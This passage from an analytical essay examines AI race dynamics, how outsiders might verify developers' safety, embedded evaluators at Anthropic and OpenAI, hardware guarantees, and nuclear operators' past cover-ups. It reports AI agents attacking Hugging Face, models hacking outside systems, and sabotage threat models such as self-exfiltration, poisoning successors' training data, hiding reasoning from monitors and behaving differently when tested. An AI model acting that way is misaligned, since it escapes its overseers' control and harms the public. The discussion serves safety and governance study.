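The paper also distinguishes a frontrunner, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The two may therefore have different values of g. If the frontrunner's is 5 and the laggard's is 20, the laggard will be fast whatever the frontrunner does. The frontrunner would be careful if its rival were, but it can foresee that the laggard will be fast, so it will be fast too. A treaty would then have to remove the laggard's temptation, by penalising speed or by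 giving the laggard a share of the frontrunner's gains.

### Races that last for months or years

The two developers in this game choose once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can set their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's AI. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

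They found the same three cases. When the danger is low compared with the profits, the firms cannot agree to hold development to the pace of safety, because either would do better by racing. When the danger is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, and when it is high, only restraint can last.

The boundaries depend on three quantities. Let v be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed, a the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and b the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. The danger, λ, is the constant rate of disaster that would make an all-out race as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does. Restraint can last only if

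λ ≥ (1 − v) × (a − b),

and racing stops sustaining itself once

λ > (1 − v) × a.

In one example, v is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would prefer joint restraint. But a firm that is slightly ahead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and its rival keeps racing. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. Faster progress on safety widens the range in which restraint can last, so sharing safety research could help rivals trust each other as well as make their models safer.

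Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of breakthroughs late. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a developer who cheats build a larger lead before anyone responds. When the danger is high enough, restraint lasts no matter how long the delay is.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing to take AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It estimates that if they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they are all under the same limit on the share of computing each uses to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%.

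The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from an AI Futures Project scenario. Because Gan also set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, the model cannot show that real companies compete this hard. Its comparisons between policies are more useful. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Making all three spend a quarter of their computing on safety, five times the assumed share, would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%.

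According to Gan, the White House accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company would still gain as much from going faster.

The race would slow if companies published every discovery immediately, since none could get ahead. That supports the proposal in AI 2040 to publish all AI research. But Gan adds that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot keep published findings from foreign rivals.

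### Harm to people outside the race

The calculations so far count only the developers' own losses. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from training a new model and lose 100 in a disaster. It will go ahead if the risk is below 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If the disaster would cost everyone together 1,000, and nobody else gains from the model, the right threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. At a risk of 5%, the developer would gain 5 on average, while the world as a whole would lose 40.

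This fits the accident view poorly because the developer has made no mistake. Peer reviewers could confirm that the risk was exactly 5%, and the developer could still go ahead. INPO's members faced a milder version of this problem because, as "hostages of each other", they bore much of the harm themselves.

Outsiders may also benefit, which would raise the right threshold. If the model were worth 50 to everyone together, the threshold would be 5%. Some developers expect very large public benefits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A patient who will die without a cure might accept a higher risk than a healthy person would, and neither has a vote in the company's decision.

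A government can correct some of this at home. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against superintelligence, Aguirre (2026) calls for licences, liability for AI companies and criminal liability for their executives. If liability raised the developer's own loss from 100 to 500, its threshold would fall from 10% to 2%. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst disasters would leave no court to order payment.

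A government's decisions about AI risk also affect people it doesn't represent. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a disaster that killed everyone. Even if it regulated its developers perfectly, its threshold for acceptable risk could be much too high for other countries. Those countries would want a say in setting the threshold, and nuclear peer review has never given them one.

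### When honest developers disagree

Now suppose that the developers care about everyone and agree on the right risk threshold, but each have to estimate the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will still act too often if any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member decides. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

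Suppose that the true risk of training a certain model is 15%, and five developers all agree that nobody should train it if the risk is above 10%. They estimate the risk independently, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each developer then has a 16% chance of estimating the risk at below 10% and proceeding by mistake. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one proceeds.

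The figure would be 29% with two developers and 82% with ten. The developers' estimates are right on average, and an inspector looking for bad faith would find none, because no developer has lied, cut corners or put its own interests first.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The members can share their evidence. Each can demand a wider margin of safety, because a member who is alone in being willing to proceed is probably wrong. Or they can agree to follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they disagree with it.

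| Rule | Chance that someone trains the model |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| Each proceeds only if its own estimate is below 5% | 11% |
| All follow a majority vote | 3% |
| All act on the average of the five estimates | 1% |

The last two rules support the accident view, since peer review lets developers compare estimates before they act. But the rules work only if the more optimistic developer accepts the outcome. A developer that is sure its model is safe will think the vote was a mistake, so the others will want to verify that it has stopped, even if they trust its motives.

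The figures also assume that the estimates are independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a mistake would be 16% with or without a vote. Developers hire from one another and use many of the same testing methods, so the true chance is probably somewhere between 16% and the figure for independent estimates. A review team that ran its own tests would therefore help more than one that only checked the developer's calculations.

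The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he realised uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. Other scientists may have made the same choice. After war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues what he had realised, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project.

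Caution can be overdone, however. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour their advice, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

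The objection is weaker for loss of control. People could criticise or ignore most of history's mavericks if they turned out to be wrong, but nobody could undo the training of a model that had escaped for good. The objection is stronger against a treaty that requires unanimous consent for every step. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one member can block a decision, as in the UN Security Council. If every state has to ratify an AI treaty before it takes effect, the most sceptical government can block it for everyone.

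### More teams, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who knowingly accept danger in order to win, unlike those in the unilateralist's curse, who misjudge it. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

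A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If n teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's skill, even their own, each chooses μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. The next table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1. In this case, the largest possible gap in skill counts twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

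| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

If five teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, halving the hostility between them would cut the risk from 60% to 20%, because each would mind losing less. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by making a victory riskier. Danger also grows with numbers in the unilateralist's curse, but for a different reason.

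Armstrong and colleagues conclude that competing teams would be safer knowing less about one another. When two teams know they are close, the one behind can hope to overtake by dropping a few precautions, and the leader drops some of its own in response. Their conclusion seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden progress makes restraint harder.

The two papers differ in what a team can do with information about its rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, teams have no agreement to enforce, so they can use the information only to judge how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to a breach by speeding up themselves, so openness deters cheating. Treaty inspectors should therefore try to check whether each party is keeping to the limits without revealing how close its next AI model is to its rival's.

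### How far the estimates diverge

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. When they asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. The median was 10% when the question asked specifically about people's inability to control AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is three years old and predates the attack on Hugging Face, so today's figures may be different.

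Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in April 2023. He warned that such figures are imprecise, because his answer to the same question might be 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others. If one expert's estimates vary that much, a standard deviation of 5 points between five developers seems too low. With a standard deviation of 15 points, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five would wrongly train the model, and a majority vote would still approve it 27% of the time.

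Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

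Others in the industry reject such fears. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Huang and Zuckerberg have played down the danger too.

In September 2026, Trump continued to support frontier AI development and called AI a critical race against China (Feng and Martínez, 2026, *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears*). Later that month, Aguirre reports, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

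In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. In the same speech he urged China to master advanced chips and basic software for itself. He has since called repeatedly for human control of AI, and the Party journal *Qiushi* has warned of a threat to human survival. But neither has said how likely a disaster is or how much development China would give up to avoid one.

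Some of these people were answering different questions. A bad outcome could mean extinction, a takeover or an economic collapse, over ten years or a hundred. But the gap between estimates of a quarter and practically zero is too wide for different definitions to explain.

In the two-developer game, such a gap would put rivals in different rows of the table. Suppose g is 1 and one developer believes the original numbers. It will be careful whatever its rival does. If the rival thinks every risk is a hundred times smaller, its thresholds are 0.02 and 0.09 instead of 2 and 9, so it will be fast whatever the first developer does. Both sincerely want to avoid a disaster, but they act differently because they disagree about the size of the risk.

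Better evidence of the danger might persuade a sceptical government to take more care, and so might a penalty that applied whatever it believed about the danger. Reassurance about its rival would not, because it already expects the rival to be careful. An agreement between a worried government and a sceptical one would therefore need some verification, even if neither had hostile intentions.

### Why leaders may not say what they believe

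A leading developer could exaggerate the danger to persuade governments to impose rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of the proposals to slow down made this objection. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

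Playing down the danger can be strategic too. A company that sells chips to every developer would lose money if they all slowed down. A government that thinks it is "leading by a lot", as Trump put it, has reason to resist a pause that would let others catch up, while one that is behind has reason to ask for a pause. Either government might also weaken its negotiating position by telling its rival how frightened it was. These motives don't prove that anyone is insincere, since people often come to believe what suits them.

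Leaders' actions, and the conditions they attach to them, are better evidence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance". The administration would find it hard to reverse course after ruling that out in advance, so his statement is stronger evidence of its reluctance than a remark about hoaxes.

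Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, but Amodei left limits on the pace of development to coordination among companies and then among governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". A developer whose g was below 2 would not need that assurance before slowing down. His conditions suggest that even a developer openly afraid of losing control thinks it would give up too much by being careful alone.

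The United States and China have not yet made each other a comparable offer. The incident channel they agreed to in September does not slow either of them down, so neither can learn much from it about what the other would give up.

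## Whether outsiders can check competence rather than intent

A government could convince its rivals that it fears losing control of AI and still misjudge the risks of its own models, as honest developers could in the earlier example. Proving its good faith would not protect its neighbours from that mistake.

Those neighbours would need to know that the developer understands its model, that its tests measure the behaviour that matters, and that it would stop if the model failed those tests. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. Its engineers might run thousands of careful tests of whether the model will help a terrorist, but never test what the model does when it finds a way out of the test environment.

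### Traces and judgements

Diversion leaves traces that inspectors can detect, such as missing plutonium or a secret enrichment plant. Finding one such plant is enough to prove that the state broke its promise, and even inspectors from rival countries can agree that it exists.

Nobody can measure competence by counting. A developer that employs 200 safety researchers may still ignore their warnings. A reviewer has to judge methods, staff and culture, and equally good reviewers can reach different verdicts from the same records. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to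 interpret it.

Willingness to stop is easier to document. A developer can write down in advance which test results would halt training and who has the authority to halt it, and reviewers can look at its past decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A reviewer would want to read those warnings and the replies to them, but no published safety policy contains them.

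### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

A safety case consists of a main claim divided into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. A reviewer looks for a smaller claim that may be false and asks how much of the case would still hold without it.

Anthropic wrote something close to a safety case in 2025. It argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen. A model might poison the training data of its successors, for example, or copy itself out of the company. Three general claims counted against all nine:

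- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its restrictions as a sign that its abilities were limited. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model that is easy to trick can still be capable. Anthropic's published results also left out the most expensive ways of getting good work from the model, such as running it 1,000 times and taking a vote. METR thought these methods might let it do hour-long software tasks reliably, but would be too costly and impractical to make it dangerous.

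METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning as they work, and Anthropic expected a deceptive model to reveal its deception there or elsewhere. METR replied that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad aims by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning, and that Anthropic might therefore be overconfident about its monitoring.

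The evaluators also asked for information missing from the report: how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a deceptive persona in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle. An earlier draft of their review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR ultimately agreed that the risk was low.

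That verdict depended partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities. The developer of a more capable model can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do harm, so it has to show that the model would not do harm even though it could. Researchers know much less about how to show that.

Evaluators disagree about whether safety cases are the right place to start. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants embedded evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about the danger, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Both approaches could be useful at the same company, since a reviewer who finds a claim too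 vague to test can ask for a precise one.

### What 3,000 trials can show

Suppose that a model fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs enough trouble-free trials that a model with exactly that failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

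0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the number rises to about 4,700. Showing a failure rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a model doing a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day. People can tolerate that many clumsy answers, but even a single escape by the model might be too many.

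Trials are often less independent than they look. A developer might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the model nearly always behaves the same way in the same scenario, the developer learns little more than it would from 30 trials, which can only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

A bigger problem is that people may use the model in situations the tests rarely covered. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it finds a working password for someone else's computer, and 1 in 10,000 test tasks exposes such a password. The model has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If companies then use it for work in which 1 in 100 tasks exposes a password, it will fail 1% of the time, ten times the rate the tests seemed to rule out. More trials of the same kind would eventually reveal the fault, but a developer would find it much faster by thinking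 of the password problem and testing for it. Even that test could be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

The timing of tests matters too. Outside evaluators have often seen a model only shortly before its release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model that its staff use. An outsider has to see the company at work to judge these risks.

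### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries, with government support, agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

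The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. It promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

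Anthropic chose its own evaluators, starting with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, although it thinks governments or a shared fund should, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture may be big enough to risk offending Anthropic, but a foreign government would have no particular reason to think so.

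On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists requirements for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and owning no shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

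METR's November assessment was an early test of the right to publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether this affected important findings. It could also disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but says the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers learn what METR concluded but often cannot check its reasoning. This makes it harder for other scientists to tell good evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones, which Cotra sees as an important benefit of publishing evidence.

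The writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

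Such ties are normal in nuclear peer review, and the people who best understand frontier models have often worked alongside those who build them. But reviewers who are friends of the staff will not satisfy a government that suspects a cover-up. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors home, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR could publish an alarming conclusion about an Anthropic model but could not stop the model's training.

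Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, but the company has so far offered less. On 16 November it named four assessors for a first phase: METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research organisations Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. They will examine training, tests and the company's internal use of models, within agreed limits on access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its work addresses one of the neighbours' main questions, whether the tests measure what matters.

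NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* included rules for resolving disputes and publishing results, and Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work. But OpenAI chose the assessors and voluntarily agreed on the limits with them, so the main penalty for a bad finding would be publicity.

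### The White House Accord and audit laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is less demanding of companies than Amodei's plan. It has four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
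| Internal check | A team within the company | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

Each company finds its own outside auditor. How much the auditor sees will probably depend on what the company agrees to, because the industry still has no common standard for access. A bad finding goes to the company's own directors. They could order managers to delay a model, but they also answer to shareholders who may lose money from the delay. The accord creates no regulatory requirement that would support the directors' decision.

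Still, a careful committee could find out whether managers would stop a training run by asking before each one which results would end it, then comparing the answer with what managers did. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually give auditors firmer criteria. Basu reported that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. No other state had required this. A developer that dislikes its auditor's questions will no longer be able to stop audits altogether. But no developer has yet had to choose an auditor under this law, show it anything or respond to a bad report, so it is too early to know how strict the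 audits will be.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. An accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules, but there are no equivalent rules for keeping control of AI. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan, which is useful, but may have no accepted way to tell whether the plan is good enough. Inspectors who look for cheating under a treaty have the same problem if the treaty's limits are badly chosen.

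In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace AI development and set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. If these limits became law, a bad finding could have consequences even if the developer were unwilling to act on it.

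### What a foreign reviewer would learn

None of these checks lets a rival government examine a developer for itself. The Chinese government can read METR's conclusions about Anthropic, but it would have to trust an American non-profit that Anthropic invited in and whose best evidence Anthropic removed. The American government would have just as little reason to trust a Chinese evaluator's report on a Chinese developer.

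If a Chinese reviewer took METR's place, they would see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public because it could help other developers. To judge whether engineers understand a model, the reviewer has to learn how they trained it, where it fails and which remedies worked. An army could use those facts to attack a model its enemy relies on. An inspector who counts chips learns less, and a guard can keep them away from the engineers.

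Commercial rivals have begun to overcome a similar problem. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company admits an evaluator that also works with its main competitor. OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should make it harder for assessors to carry secrets to their next job. The United States and China could in principle admit evaluators from a country that both trust. But those evaluators would need to be among the world's best and would be obvious targets for both countries' spies.

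Publishing the evidence would make foreign visits unnecessary. Cotra notes that companies find it socially and legally hard to share details privately with competitors, so their researchers mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents. Chinese researchers could learn from the same documents. They would gain most from reports on how developers monitor their models. Competitors could copy those monitoring methods without learning how to train a more capable model.

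### What AI chips could prove

Hardware could let a foreign reviewer check some things without seeing anything secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips with an added security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and prevent it from breaking agreed rules.

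Rivals would have to trust the added processor, which one of them might have built with a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, that must produce matching outputs before the chip will work. Each bloc could also supply an enclosure, with one inside the other. Inspectors from both sides would watch production and take apart perhaps one chip in 1,000.

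If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, this sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if there were only one altered chip, the chance would be 0.1%. A cheat would need many such chips to train a large model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to extract a finished model from the system. They therefore propose also tracking chips through the supply chain, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for cheats. They think a basic version of the system could grow fairly quickly, but high assurance would take longer.

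Such chips would be most useful for checking facts about computing. They could show that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, or that a developer had run a particular test on the same model it later released and reported the true score. They might even settle whether a developer would stop, if the chips blocked further training of a model that had failed an agreed test.

But the chips could not show that the test was good, that engineers understood why the model passed it, or that the model had the aims they intended. They also could not show whether staff felt able to report a problem that no test had covered. A perfect record of OpenAI's computing in July would have shown which models ran and for how long, but somebody would still have had to assess whether the barrier around them was strong enough.

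## Whether nuclear operators who wanted safety told the truth

The accident view depends on people reporting what went wrong, because peer review and incident channels fail if nobody does. Nuclear operators had strong reasons to prevent accidents, but several hid faults and mistakes that could have caused one.

Governments hid facts about the first large accidents. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. Less than two weeks after the explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The British government announced the fire, but the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report stayed secret for 30 years. Both sites made plutonium for weapons, so supporters of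 the accident view can reasonably attribute the secrecy to the arms race, but they cannot explain later cases at power stations this way.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had control rods that could briefly raise its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. The upper part of each rod absorbed the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and a length of graphite hung below it. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorbing part arrived.

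*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's safety advisory group INSAG, reports that engineers measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4, the reactor that later exploded. The reactor's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he never did. Many engineers thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they did, in almost every detail, on 26 April 1986.

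The failure to fix the rods looks more like neglect than secrecy, but the authorities had been secretive about an earlier accident. When a fuel channel broke at Leningrad 1 in 1975, they blamed a manufacturing defect. A commission's recommendations the next year imply that its members knew the reactor's design was at fault, yet nobody told the operators of the other RBMKs. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documents contained no warning that the emergency system could have the opposite of its intended effect. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had reason to blame the designers, but INSAG also concluded that the operators had not known why withdrawing so many rods was dangerous.

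In August 1986, Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign specialists in Vienna. They blamed the operators for breaking rules and did not reveal the defect in the control rods. INSAG found this account plausible and based its first report on it, which the IAEA circulated as *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). But the Soviet authorities had announced their main technical remedies within six weeks of the explosion, including keeping nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The designers therefore seem to have known what needed fixing more than two months before the Vienna meeting.

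Some Western analysts could not reproduce the surge in power from the Soviet figures, and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In its 1992 report, INSAG withdrew several accusations against the operators. It still thought they had made serious mistakes, and it was not certain that the rods had caused the final surge. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that the managers of the design bureau and the scientific institute responsible for the reactor had refused to give his team the recorded data.

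### TEPCO's falsified records

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran 17 reactors, and an American contractor, General Electric, inspected many of their parts. When inspectors found cracks in the steel cylinders around several reactor cores, their reports often mentioned the cracks in the English version but not in the Japanese one, according to TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*. In 1993, staff at Fukushima Daiichi 1 found a crack in a pipe that would spray water on the core in an emergency. They fitted four clamps and painted them black so that nobody would notice.

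In 1998, government inspectors followed up an anonymous tip about cracks in another Fukushima reactor. TEPCO had mention of the cracks deleted from the English report as well, and hid the cracks themselves with a metal plate.

Two years later, an employee of General Electric's subsidiary wrote to the regulator and gave his name. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) described what happened next:

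- On 4 July 2000, the day after he wrote, the regulator asked TEPCO to check. TEPCO answered the same day that it could not confirm the problem.
- In September, the regulator's inspectors visited the plant and found nothing.
- On 25 December, the regulator sent TEPCO documents that included the whistleblower's name and signature.

TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and quietly repaired the equipment before the regulator first investigated, according to sources cited in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. TEPCO opened a thorough investigation only in May 2002, after General Electric reported the misconduct to it, and the public found out in August.

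TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) admitted misconduct in 16 of 29 suspected cases but said that none had affected safety. The regulator preliminarily found that six of the 29 might have involved a failure to meet technical requirements.

TEPCO said its maintenance staff had cared most about finishing inspections and restarting reactors on schedule. They came to believe they did not have to report defects they thought were safe. TEPCO's full Japanese report explained that electricity was also scarce for several years from 1990, so finishing before the summer peak became an overriding goal. The reporting rules were not always clear, which made it easier to decide that a crack did not have to be reported.

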